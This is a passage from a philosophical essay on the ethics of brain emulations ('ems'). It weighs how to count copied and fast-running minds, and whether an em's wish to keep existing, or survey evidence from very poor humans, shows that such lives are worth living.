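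It is less obvious when one stream becomes two. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise, first by drawing an imaginary plane down the middle, which changes nothing, then by sliding in a thin insulator, and finally by moving the halves apart. He thinks one stream becomes two when the insulator goes in. Before that, a blockage in one half would have sent current through the other, but afterwards each half would compute independently if its inputs changed. So doubling each small component and rejoining the outputs doesn't double the mind, but running a complete backup machine in lockstep does. If every em in world E had such a backup for reliability, the ems couldn't tell, but there would be 20 trillion streams of experience.

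Bostrom also argues that the quantity of experience can be a fraction. If a computer's parts follow their rules only with a certain probability, a lucky run may still go through all the right states. As the parts become more random, the machine gradually goes from running the program to imitating it by chance, and he thinks any sharp line between the two would be arbitrary. He suggests that such a machine might hold, say, 0.85 of a mind. A pain in such a mind would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, in the sense that one person's headache is less pain than two people's. This strange result arises for unreliable machines whether or not we accept Duplication.

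### Kent's case for variety

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent is less sure that the value of replicas can be added together. He imagines that Alice, Bob and others are 21 and terminally ill, with healthy brains that we can scan before they die. We may run one good life of Alice's $N$ times, or $N$ different good lives of $N$ different people, either all at once or one after another. The emulations are sealed off and deterministic, nobody outside observes them, and no copy knows of any other. Kent sees no reason to care whether the lives run together or in sequence, but he finds it harder to say whether it matters that they are all Alice's. Simple addition gives the same value either way, so it always favours running Alice's life repeatedly, because one scan is cheaper than $N$.

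Kent distinguishes two intuitions against counting a copy's life as much as a new person's. "Replication futility" holds that repeating Alice's life adds nothing, and "replication inferiority" holds that it adds less than a new person's life would. Kent admits that the usual reason for diminishing value doesn't apply. We enjoy an eleventh orange less because we have tired of oranges, but nobody tires of repeated Alices, and Alice herself remembers only one life. He still finds it hard to believe that creating a billion identical Alices is as good as creating a billion different people. He adds that it seems unjust to give one person $N$ lives and everyone else none.

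Both thoughts are reasonable, but neither shows that the second Alice has less welfare than the first. A collection of lives can be duller, or a distribution less fair, even if each life is just as good for the person living it. Kent also cites Parfit, who thought being duplicated would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doubles the years to be lived. But Parfit was asking what the original person had reason to want, not how good the outcome is. Kent's example also contains only good lives, and few people would say that the billionth identical run of a torture is harmless, or even much less bad than the first.

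The case for full counting is therefore stronger for suffering than for happiness. Someone could count every replica's welfare in full and treat variety as a separate good. This would keep most of what is attractive in Kent's view without implying that torturing additional replicas matters little.

If replicas count for less, the effect on world E could be enormous. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human. If all the ems in world E came from 1,000 people, there would be 10 billion copies of each. Kent argues that tiny differences between copies can't restore their full value. If an identical second run of Alice's life is worth little, so is one in which a pixel of her visual field is briefly the wrong shade. Otherwise an AI told to maximise the number of distinct good lives would find the good life that takes the fewest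 resources to run, and run it everywhere with trivial variations.

Kent offers no formula for the discount, but suppose the second copy in a clan counts half, the third a third, and so on. Then $k$ copies count for about

$$\ln k + 0.58$$

lives, which is 23.6 for 10 billion copies. The ems of world E would add 118,000 units of welfare instead of 50 trillion, next to the humans' 600 billion. Kent notes that the repugnant conclusion might fail for a similar reason, if lives barely worth living are so drab that they are all nearly the same.

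But that discount is far too large for most ems. Two copies of Ines who have spent a century in different cities with different colleagues aren't near-replicas in Kent's sense, although a thousand spurs checking the same contract might be. Kent says any sensible measure probably treats all living humans as different enough to count fully, and warns that arguing otherwise risks being one of the "lightly coded attempts to dehumanize" some group. An employer who says its staff are all just copies of one lawyer deserves the same suspicion.

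### Fast and slow minds

Hanson thinks a typical em would run at a thousand times human speed. If Ines runs at that speed, her 230 subjective years take 84 calendar days. Shulman and Bostrom hold that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being extra life brings. On that measure, running faster than a human multiplies her welfare per calendar year by a thousand but leaves her lifetime welfare at 29,200 points.

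Speed then makes little difference on a total view. Because costs scale with speed, the hardware that runs one fast em could instead run a thousand ems at human speed, and both arrangements produce a thousand subjective years per calendar year. But a head count on any given day would be one in the first case and a thousand in the second. Hanson discusses the same problem in politics. He thinks one vote per em would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible.

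The case for subjective time usually rests on examples like one in Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* (2023). Probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people simulate all of it several times, with some runs taking under an hour and others taking decades. Every run feels the same from the inside, so each may seem equally good for the one who lives it. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* states a principle that would support this conclusion, that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't tell subjectively which one you are.

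Mogensen thinks this argument begs the question. To say that Simone can't tell two runs apart, we have to match moments in one with moments in the other. If we match them by the clock, she is a child in one run while old in the other. If we match them by subjective time, we have assumed what we set out to show. It also isn't enough that some matching exists. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another such mind feels it for two. Every moment of the first pain matches a moment of the second that feels just the same, but the second pain is surely worse.

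Another argument is that each run carries out the same computation, and standard models of computation do not include time. Mogensen answers that experience unfolds in time, so a model without time leaves something out.

He also doubts that felt duration could matter once we say what it is. On one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to outside events, as people report after car crashes. But a pain isn't worse merely because your thoughts are racing during it. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, and time feels longer when there are more of them. More frames might mean more pain if there are unconscious gaps between them for extra frames to fill. If a frame lasts $x$ milliseconds and a gap $y$, however, filling every gap multiplies the pain by at most

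$$1 + \frac{y}{x}.$$

If conscious experience comes in frames of 10 milliseconds separated by gaps of 90, filling the gaps could increase the amount of experience per second at most tenfold. A thousandfold increase would require us to be conscious for only a thousandth of our waking lives. Even then, the amount of clock time filled with pain would be what matters.

Mogensen finds clock time more plausible than it first appears, but he doesn't argue for it directly, and he allows that neither kind of duration may matter in itself. Measuring by clock time has very odd results for ems. The Ines who retires for only 20 years had a life that came out below zero. If she works at a thousand times human speed, her 200 working years last 73 days, and by the clock they count for −146 points instead of −146,000. If she then retires at human speed, her retirement counts for 116,800 points, and her life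 is splendid. Slowing her retirement to a thousandth of human speed would make it a thousand times better, without using more hardware and without her noticing anything. Measured by the clock, torture would also be almost harmless if an owner ran it fast enough.

These results are hard to believe, and they seem a better reason to reject clock time than the arguments that Mogensen rebuts. His doubts about felt duration matter less here than in a comparison of humans and hummingbirds, because ems all run models of human brains. A subjective hour can therefore mean the amount of brain activity that would take a human brain an hour, whatever that feels like. Using this measure still assumes that the same activity has the same value at any speed. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between objective and subjective duration as an open question.

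### What estimates of digital minds count

Forecasters of digital minds have to choose a unit to count. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) predicts that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that would cover several orders of magnitude. Most of these are AI systems such as virtual friends and assistants, not ems. He counts them by visible traits like stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything.

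He considers counting individuals, computations, welfare or social influence, and settles mainly on individuals, which he identifies by the roles they fill for people. One model on one cluster of chips might talk to customers as a hundred different virtual friends, and he would count a hundred. For some purposes he also weights systems by "mindedness". He scores each of five traits from 1 to 3, squares the sum and divides by 225, so a system with top marks counts as 1. A hundred virtual friends who each score 7 out of 15 then count as about 22. If each is active for an hour a day, on average about four are running at once. The same equipment could therefore be counted as 1, 4, 22 or 100 digital minds, depending on whether one counts models, friends running at once, friends weighted by mindedness or all the friends.

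Shiller's choice suits his purpose, since a person's attachment to a virtual friend doesn't depend on which chips the friend shares. It would suit ems badly, because a thousand spurs might fill one role at one law firm, and a count by roles could miss 999 streams of experience. For ems whose welfare matters, it is safer to count subjective hours and report lives separately. The two counts can differ greatly. If the 10 trillion ems in a world like E were all one-hour spurs, they would have about as many waking hours in total as 7.4 million people with lives as long as Ines's.

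## Whether wanting to exist shows that a life is worth living

Counting subjective hours gives the size of an em population but doesn't tell us whether the hours are good ones. Ines came out at −80 on hedonic scores that nobody can measure precisely enough, so it is tempting to skip the arithmetic and ask her. A defender of the em world could argue like this:

1. Ems usually have the right to end themselves.
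2. Most never use it, and most agree to copying.
3. People are good judges of whether their own lives are worth living.
4. So most ems have lives worth living.

Bryan Caplan made a similar argument about humans on Econlib in 2011, in reply to Benatar. He wrote that almost everyone says they are glad to be alive, and that their behaviour confirms it, because life is a good with virtually "free disposal". Hanson (1994) reasons similarly about copying. Ems who copy themselves a lot may become poorer per head, but he thinks this isn't bad from their point of view, because they show by their choice that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one. He compares them to parents who prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure.

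A couple's decision to have a child is good evidence that they want one, but much weaker evidence about how the child's life will go. An em's decision to copy herself has a similar weakness as evidence, because although she knows her copy's character far better than any parent knows an unborn child's, she doesn't have to live the copy's life. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one commenter said that some people would agree to be copied with few or no assurances about what happens to the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies, and the commenter thought there were already many of them. Their consent is almost no evidence about the quality of the copies' lives. The copies' own wish to keep living is better evidence, provided they are free to stop.

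### Whether ems could leave

Caplan (2016) doubts that they would be. He expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves "with little human personality". He argues that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what the copies wake up to, and self-interest would lead them to pick docile people. They could run a few dozen copies of a person under life-or-death incentives to find out how much that person can do, then threaten every other copy with terrible pain for doing less. Caplan isn't troubled by this forecast, because he doesn't think ems would be conscious.

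Peter McCluskey, commenting on the post, doubted that owners could supervise ems this closely. If a human owner checks on fast ems once a day, the ems live three or four years between checks. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. That is a fair point about human owners, but another em could supervise them at full speed. Hanson replies differently in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, saying that a low wage "is just not like being a slave", since most humans who ever lived were poor and did not live as slaves do.

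Hanson is right that poverty and slavery are different things, but the argument from preference also requires that ems be able to end their lives for good, and copying makes that harder to guarantee. If Ines ends herself on Tuesday, whoever holds her archive can restart her as she was on Monday. Her employer could treat her decision as a fault, restore an earlier version and change whatever upset her. A survey of running ems would then find hardly anyone who wanted to stop. An effective right to leave would therefore have to cover the archives as well as the running copy. It would also have to bind lenders, who lose money if an em quits before repaying the loan for her hardware.

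If ems can't leave, their staying isn't evidence of anything, and the argument fails at its first premise. The rest of this section assumes that they can leave.

### Reasons to go on that aren't about a good life

People go on living for many reasons. Some readers who commented on Caplan's 2011 post mentioned fear of dying, religious belief and the grief a death would cause the family. Other people keep going because they have work to do for somebody else. An em could have any of these reasons and still get little out of her own life.

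Burri (2019), in *The Option Value of Life*, tries to separate the wish to go on living from any benefit of doing so. In a case called Two Lives, you can die painlessly in your sleep tonight or seven years from now. If you choose the seven years, you will forget having chosen, and by the end your life will have the same overall value as if you had died tonight. Most people Burri has asked strongly prefer the longer life, although by stipulation it is no better for them. Burri suggests that they may be applying a rule of thumb that longer lives are usually better, or that they have an ingrained aversion to death, which evolution would have favoured.

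Ems would probably share that aversion. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans" and keep them even when they no longer serve a purpose. If the aversion is strong enough to make people choose seven years worth nothing, it could presumably make some choose seven years slightly worse than nothing.

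Burri's main argument is that going on can be sensible even if the future looks bad, because you can decide again later. The figures from the paper's example, which concerns a patient, also fit an em who is about to change jobs. Suppose her life so far is worth 500. There is a 90% chance that the new job will be miserable and bring her lifetime total down to 400, and a 10% chance that it will be pleasant and bring it up to 600. If she had to commit herself now to staying for good, she could expect a total of only 420. But suppose she can try the job and stop if it turns out badly, and that finding out costs her $x$. Her expected total is then

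$$0.9(500 - x) + 0.1 \times 600 = 510 - 0.9x,$$

which is above 500 as long as $x$ is less than about 11. A million ems in her position would all want to go on today, although 900,000 of them have a miserable job ahead.

This weakens the argument from preference less than it seems to, because the same freedom to reconsider lets ems end a bad stretch quickly. If em life were bad and ems responded only to that, many would soon stop. We would then need another explanation for an em who has done the same unpleasant work for a century and still wants more. She may be afraid of stopping, attached to something other than her own comfort, or enjoying herself more than an observer would guess. Or somebody may have chosen her because she would never want to stop.

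### Copies that want more copies

Suppose a thousand ems each come from a different person, and only one of them will accept copying at the going wage. If she doubles in number every month and the other 999 are never copied, then after twenty months there are 1,048,576 of her, and 99.9% of all ems agree to copying. This would happen whether she was happy or miserable, as long as she kept agreeing to be copied and did the work.

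This is why Hanson expected in 1994 that ems would come to value life even when it is hard, although he thinks few people who would make productive ems would now be willing to work at subsistence levels. He mentions that someone might use drugs or torture to change an em's values, trying again from the same starting point until it worked. He doesn't advocate this, and suspects that human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

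So ordinary people would mostly turn down the work, and the ems who do it would mostly accept. The ordinary people's refusal doesn't show that they are right, because somebody who refuses a subsistence wage today is usually comparing it with a better wage, not with never having existed. But the prediction undermines the ems' acceptance as independent evidence that their lives are worth living, since they exist because they, or the ems they were copied from, accepted the work.

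In a comment on Caplan's 2011 post, the engineer J. Storrs Hall took the same fact as a point in favour of building intelligent machines. He wrote that we can be sure a machine will want to exist because "we can make it that way". If wanting to exist were enough to make a life worth living, anyone could guarantee that a mind's life was worth living by making it want to exist, whatever else happened to it. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, replied that wanting to be alive is not the same as being happy to be alive.

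### How much the wish is worth as evidence

We can put rough numbers on the problem. Let $p$ be the probability, before we ask, that an em's life is good, meaning above zero. Let $a$ be the share of ems with good lives who want to go on, and $b$ the share of ems with bad lives who do. If an em tells us that it wants to go on, the probability that its life is good becomes

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

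Start at even odds, so that $p$ is 0.5. The percentages below are only illustrations.

| | Good lives, want to go on | Bad lives, want to go on | Chance of a good life if the em wants to go on | Chance of a good life if it wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| After selection | 100% | 95% | 51% | 0% |

In the first row, the wish to live is useful evidence because most people with bad lives don't have it. In the second row, nearly every em has the wish, so learning that an em has it changes the probability that its life is worth living by about one percentage point.

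A wish to stop would still be very informative after selection, but only 2.5% of the ems in the second row have it, and lenders would avoid financing more like them. The wish to live would remain as informative as in the first row only if about two-thirds of the ems with bad lives still wanted to stop after selection. It is hard to see how an em economy could run on workers like that, or why anyone would keep copying them.

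A large population doesn't make this evidence strong, because the ems' answers wouldn't be independent. Suppose a hundred ems tell us that they want to go on. If we treat their answers as independent, the second row's figures raise the probability that em lives are typically good from 50% to above 99%. But Hanson told Horgan that most ems would descend from a few hundred people. As evidence, the answers of a hundred copies of one keen lawyer are much closer to one answer than to a hundred, and the same lenders and employers picked all the other ems too.

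Someone could reject the whole calculation by defining a life worth living as one that the person wants to have. The ems' lives would then be worth living by definition, so evidence would be irrelevant. But Hall's machine would also be a success, however badly it feels. On a more careful version, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies all of a person's desires. That view seems respectable, but it makes the wish to exist only one desire among many. Ines also wants shorter days and more time with her husband, and gets neither.

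### An em who is miserable and loves life

Health economists use a unit that seems suited to this problem, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1, a year in a state neither better nor worse than being dead counts as 0, and a worse year can count as less than 0. We could ask whether an average year of em life is worth more than 0 QALYs.

One common way to calculate QALYs is to ask people how many years with an illness they would trade for fewer healthy years. If ten years with the illness seem exactly as good to them as six healthy years, each year with it counts as 0.6. An em who would rather have another year than none therefore gets a score above zero simply because she wants to go on. If selection has made her want to go on whatever her life is like, it has also raised her QALYs, so they can't be used to check whether that preference shows her life is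 worth living.

Scoring an em's moods directly could give a very different answer from asking her whether she wants to go on living. Suppose an em feels miserable for 95% of her waking hours and all right for the other 5%, which is 48 minutes of a 16-hour day. At the end of it she says the day was acceptable and that she would like more like it. For those 48 minutes to make up for the rest, they would have to be 19 times as good, minute for minute, as the others were bad, and feeling all right doesn't sound that good.

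She may still not be mistaken. Perhaps she cares about finishing a proof or raising a family, and knowingly accepts the misery that comes with it. If achievement and love are good for people in themselves, her life could be worth living, and her love of life would be a response to something real in it. Or she may be attached to living but not to anything in particular that her life contains. That attachment would look the same from outside and would be at least as useful to an employer. To tell the two apart, we would have to ask her what she loves about her life and check whether she has it.

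### Wanting without liking

Neuroscience can help answer whether a mind can be driven to pursue something it doesn't enjoy. The main evidence comes from research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many scientists once thought produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the experiments that changed their minds.

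Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can use these reactions to measure enjoyment. When experimenters destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two of the brain's reward areas, the rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But they licked their lips as usual when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste they had enjoyed before. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

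Similar evidence comes from humans. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to the taste of sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine drives "wanting", by which they mean a pull towards a reward, and not liking, the pleasure of having it. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use can make the wanting system oversensitive for years in vulnerable people, while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

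If an em copies a human brain accurately, it copies both systems. An engineer looking for tweaks that make ems work harder could strengthen their desire to do the next task without increasing their enjoyment of it. Their eagerness would then be poor evidence that they were enjoying themselves. The rats without dopamine enjoyed sugar but made no effort to get it, so an em who shows no enthusiasm for anything might also be enjoying more than its behaviour suggests.

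But being drawn to a sweet drink or a drug is very different from judging that one's life is worth living. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) distinguishes "wanting" from cognitive desire, the ordinary considered kind, and says a person can have one without the other. The heightened wanting in addiction also comes in bursts, often when the person encounters a reminder of the drug. When Ines thinks over her two centuries and says she would like another, she is expressing a considered desire, and the rat experiments don't show that considered desires are independent of enjoyment.

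*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a review of how well indirect tests of attitudes predict what people do, says that wanting and liking should generally rise and fall together, with addiction as the most prominent exception. Some researchers question whether the two are separate at all. Edmund Rolls's theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, is that the brain specifies each reward once, and that this specification accounts for both the effort to get the reward and the emotion on receiving it. A single specification requires fewer genes than two would. If Rolls is right, it would be harder to breed or engineer workers who are eager but enjoy nothing.

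Berridge also offers evidence bearing on the third premise, that people judge their own lives accurately. In one experiment, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, after happy faces and less after angry ones, but their reports of their own mood didn't change. He also cites studies in which people who try to explain their feelings construct a plausible story instead of reporting what they felt. These findings are a reason for some caution about self-reports, though failing to notice a brief emotion is a much smaller error than misjudging whether your whole life is good.

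This research suggests that ems could want lives they don't enjoy, but not that they probably would. Most of the case for expecting this has to come from selection.

### Getting used to it

People's preferences also adjust to their circumstances. Caplan wrote in a 2011 post that even desperately poor and severely disabled people seem to find great joy in life, thanks to "hedonic adaptation", the tendency of feelings to return towards their usual level after a change. Critics instead describe people with few options who stop wanting what they can't have and then report that they are satisfied. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

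The two processes affect welfare differently. Ines's working day came to −2, with each of its 12 hours of work scoring −1. Suppose that after a century the work no longer feels tense, and an hour of it scores 0. Her day now totals 10, so adaptation has made her life better. Now suppose instead that the work feels as it always did, but she has given up expecting anything else. Her day still totals −2. In both cases she tells an interviewer that she is content.

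Even the second kind of adjustment isn't always a distortion. Someone who stops longing for the impossible is much less frustrated, and her score should reflect that. Her contentment is more suspect if it depends on her not knowing the alternatives, or if it would disappear after a month of working shorter days.

With ems, we could test this. Someone could start two copies of Ines from the same file, give one of them four-hour working days for a year, and then ask each what she thinks of working twelve hours a day. If the rested copy were horrified at the thought of going back, we should trust the other's contentment less. The test wouldn't settle the matter, because the rested copy might only have become spoiled, but humans can't run even this test on themselves. Copying also makes the problem worse. An employer needs only one Ines who has come to terms with her work, and can then copy her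 as often as it likes. The later copies start out with her lowered expectations without ever going through the disappointment.

### Contentment, and who gets to decide

A common reply to the selection objection is that selection also favours contentment. Happy workers may be more productive, and an em who enjoys its life may need less persuading to go on with it. How competition would affect moods is a separate question, but the reply bears on $p$, the probability we give to an em's life being good before we ask whether it wants to go on. Using the percentages for ems after selection, hearing that an em wants to go on raises that probability from 70% to 71%, or from 20% to 21%. The result depends almost entirely on whatever made us expect good or bad moods in the first place. The reply is therefore a different argument for the em world, and it would be as strong if nobody had asked the ems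 anything.

The other reply is that overruling people about their own lives takes strong grounds. Critics of an em's life have at best read about what the em has lived through. *Superintelligence 18* quotes Hanson's advice to people inclined to reject a future full of ems. He compares them to parents thinking of disowning a child, and asks them first to find out what the ems enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to what the ems would criticise about our time. If they do all this and still reject that future, he says he couldn't confidently call them wrong.

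This is good advice, because evolution gave humans their wish to live too, and a critic who dismisses every selected wish would have to dismiss their own. But selection acts on something different in ems. Our ancestors didn't get to have children by saying that they considered life worth living, whereas an em's statement to that effect, which we want to use as evidence, is very close to the trait that gets it copied.

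We can also doubt an em's verdict on its own life without overruling it. If Ines wants to go on, nobody should switch her off because a philosopher has scored her life at −80, and she has a right to continue whether or not she can prove the score wrong. Making another million copies of her is a different decision, because those copies don't yet have wishes to override. We also know in advance that they will be glad to exist, or will say so, since that is partly why somebody wants to make them.

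We would learn more from choices that don't affect who gets copied. Suppose Ines could spend any hour of work unconscious, with the contract still checked, her memory of the hour filled in afterwards and her pay unchanged. If she took the offer for nearly every working hour but never for an evening at home, we would have a fair idea of how her working hours feel to her. Her employer would have no reason to care which she chose, and so no reason to have selected her for that choice.

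## What human lives suggest about poor and hard-working lives

The lives of the world's poor are better evidence than the ems' own testimony, because nobody selected the poor for saying that they want to exist. Hundreds of millions of people live on very little today, and nearly everyone did until about two centuries ago. If most of those lives were good, that is some reason to expect a poor em's life to be good too.

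People kept asking Hanson why a future of trillions of ems on near-subsistence wages didn't horrify him. He responded in a blog post called "Poor Folks Do Smile" and restated his argument in *Lift Up Your Eyes*. He argues that poor lives usually contain plenty of joy and satisfaction, though less than rich ones, and that "most lives in poor societies are well worth living". For readers who found this too abstract, he recommended a documentary about Haiti that he hadn't yet seen. Its makers spent five days filming children at play and people smiling as they remembered relatives who had died. Such a film can show that there is joy in very poor places, but not that the joy outweighs the suffering.

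In the discussion of the original post, Hanson said that the poor suffer compared with being rich, but not compared with never existing. He thought lives of continuous torture, in which people would rather be dead, were rare. One reader replied that he should ask how many people would prefer never to have been born, instead of how many would rather be dead. Another thought he had missed the obvious reason for the horror, that poverty today means dead infants, hunger and disease for very many people.

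### The ancestors argument

Hanson used the same idea to challenge Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had objected to the em scenario. Hanson said that if Armstrong thinks subsistence lives are not worth living, he must think the same of most humans who ever lived, and prefer that they had never existed. He must also see people like himself as rare exceptions, and may wonder whether his own existence justifies what his ancestors went through to produce him.

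The argument's two premises are that most of our ancestors had lives worth living and that a typical em's life would be no worse than theirs. If both are true, typical ems would have lives worth living.

Armstrong answered that he would prefer the ancestors' lives to have been better, "rather than there were more of them". He denied wanting the future to be full of people like him. He would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, or without any copy of himself, to avoid one with little individual choice and a lot of death. He wanted more excitement, freedom and fun.

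This answer is compatible with both premises. Somebody can agree that medieval peasants had lives worth living and still rank a small, flourishing population above a huge, poor one, as the average view does. But it leaves open whether the peasants' lives were worth living, which is what Hanson was asking. When another participant asked Hanson to compare his scenario with life now, he replied that this wasn't a realistic choice. He said that, compared with humanity carrying on without ems, the arrival of ems as he envisions it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway. "That sounds good to me," he wrote. In effect he was comparing worlds H and E, and Armstrong's preference for better lives over more lives doesn't settle that comparison unless Armstrong also thinks that the ems make E worse.

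Armstrong also replied that his moral theory only needs to be consistent about the future, and doesn't have to say whether the past should have happened. I find this less convincing than his first reply. Nobody has to decide whether to create medieval peasants, but if an em's life would be just like a peasant's, any judgement about the peasant's life also applies to the em's.

Caplan answers that if most people before the industrial revolution were miserable, a future of similar lives would be bad, however normal such lives have been. He also denies that em lives would resemble our ancestors' lives, because he expects most ems to be slaves, and most of our ancestors were not. According to Hanson's summary in *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan thinks only strong moral resistance would prevent ems from being enslaved.

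The challenge is persuasive partly because people are grateful to their ancestors. They are reluctant to say that it would have been better if their great-great-grandparents had never lived, partly because they themselves would then not exist. But a miserable life can have good consequences, so to test the first premise fairly, we would have to imagine an ancestor who left no descendants and ask whether that life was good for the person who lived it.

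History doesn't show clearly whether poor, hard-working people had good lives. Very few ordinary people before 1800 wrote about how they felt. Virgil's contented farmers and the cheerful peasants in medieval prayer books came from people who sold their work to the rich, as did most of the gloomy accounts. One speaker in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* claims that we are "terrified, not bribed to the continuance of our existence", but Hume was not a peasant. For most of history, roughly half of all children also died before they grew up. Judging the typical human life therefore means counting many lives that ended in childhood, and it is hard to say how good a life of two years is. Ems would not die in childhood, since an em starts life as an adult.

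Researchers have tried to fill the gap by studying living hunter-gatherers. In *Hunter-gatherer happiness*, Karnofsky discusses a survey that found an average happiness of 5.83 on a 7-point scale. He finds that suspiciously high for people with poor nutrition and health, and thinks it may reflect how they understood the questions. He would take the result very seriously if dozens more studies with different methods agreed. Even then, we would learn little from it about most of our ancestors, because most humans ever born lived after the invention of farming.

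### What very poor people report

There are much better data for the present. The psychologist Robert Biswas-Diener and a colleague interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, in brothels or on the street. Their overall life satisfaction averaged 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, just below the midpoint, compared with 2.43 for students at the city's university. But they were more satisfied with many particular parts of their lives, according to figures quoted in *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012). They averaged 2.56 for morality, 2.55 for food, 2.50 for family and 2.40 for friends. Income scored lowest, at 2.12, still above the midpoint.

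It is odd for people to be satisfied with each part of their lives but slightly dissatisfied with the whole. Perhaps they weren't asked about the parts that went badly, or they compared themselves with richer people when asked about their lives as a whole. Whatever the explanation, a researcher who asked only about life as a whole would have a much gloomier picture of these lives than one who asked about family and food.

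In a larger study, *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, Biswas-Diener and Diener interviewed 186 homeless people in Calcutta, in California and in a tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Average life satisfaction was slightly negative in both American groups but positive among Calcutta's pavement dwellers. Homeless Americans may be more isolated, or more likely to have an illness or addiction that led to their homelessness. They also live among much richer people, with whom they may compare themselves. Each of these differences could explain the result, and the study can't separate them. It does show that life satisfaction among very poor people doesn't depend only on how little they own.

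Across whole populations, however, satisfaction clearly rises with income. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, found that richer people are more satisfied with their lives than poorer people in the same country, and that the relationship is similar in most countries. Average satisfaction is also higher in richer countries. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) argues against a "romantic view" of poverty, citing Gallup polls from 2006 to 2008 in which people in poorer countries tended to be less satisfied with their standard of living.

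Hanson can accept all of this, because he says only that poor lives are good, not that they are as good as rich ones. He points out that even in poor countries, far more people call themselves very or quite happy than not very or not at all happy, and that a ranking of the happiest nations put Nigeria first. Poor people tend to give rosier answers to questions about happiness than to questions about living standards. In Brookings' *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2016), the economist Carol Graham calls one version of this the paradox of "happy peasants and frustrated achievers". Very poor people often report being very happy, and sometimes happier than slightly richer people. She attributes this partly to people's ability to adapt to adversity and partly to different norms and expectations. As with Ines, an answer that reflects lower expectations is weaker evidence than one that reflects a pleasant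 day.

### Where on the scale a life falls below zero

None of these surveys shows which score separates lives worth living from lives not worth living. A person who scores 4 out of 10 is less satisfied than one who scores 6, but both lives could be worth living, or neither. Broome's neutral level for continuing to live would correspond to some score on the scale, but that score still has to be determined.

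A few researchers have asked people where, on a scale from 0 to 10, life becomes no better than being dead. In a British study by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues (2018), people put this point between 1 and 2. A survey in Ghana and Kenya by the research organisation IDinsight got an average of 0.56. Both samples were tiny. The answers are also likely to be too low for judging whether a whole life is worth living, because a person who fears death, or has children to bring up, may prefer living at 1 to dying even if a whole life at 1 would be worse than no life at all.

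The middle of the scale is the obvious alternative, but it could class good lives as not worth living. If 0 means complete dissatisfaction and 10 complete satisfaction, 5 looks like neither. But people are dissatisfied when their lives fall short of what they wanted or expected, and a life can fall well short of that and still be good. In the Calcutta interviews, the score of 1.93 was slightly below the midpoint of the scale used there, so it would count as a life not worth living, although the same people were happy with their families, friends and food.

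To see how much the choice matters, suppose life satisfaction follows a bell curve with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.3, which is roughly what worldwide polls find. The last column repeats the calculation for a poor country with an average of 4.

| Neutral point | Share of humanity below zero | Number of people, out of 8 billion | Share below zero in a poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
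| 2 | 6% | 0.5 billion | 19% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.1 billion | 33% |
| 4 | 26% | 2.1 billion | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 3.3 billion | 67% |

Moving the neutral point from 2 to 5 adds nearly three billion people to those with lives not worth living, without changing anything about how anyone lives. It also cuts the average person's distance above zero from 3.5 points to 0.5, so the total welfare of humanity falls to a seventh of what it was. (Real answers are whole numbers, and a great many people answer exactly 5, so in practice it would also matter a lot whether those people count as being at zero or just above it.)

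In this example, Hanson's claim that most lives in poor societies are worth living holds if the neutral point is 2 or 3 and fails if it is 5. So someone could agree with him about how the poor feel but disagree about whether subsistence lives are worth living, because they set the neutral point higher. But a neutral point of 5 puts two-fifths of the people now alive below it, so the objection to creating ems would also apply to a large share of human births.

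### How much of the day people would skip

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed much of this evidence in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and guessed that about 10% of people alive today have negative wellbeing. That share corresponds to a neutral point between 2 and 3 in the table.

One of his sources does not use the ten-point scale. The psychologist Matt Killingsworth and colleagues asked Americans during the day whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if it would still get done. On average, people would have skipped about 40% of their waking time. In a further study, participants rated how good or bad their experiences were, and for most of them the good experiences still outweighed the bad.

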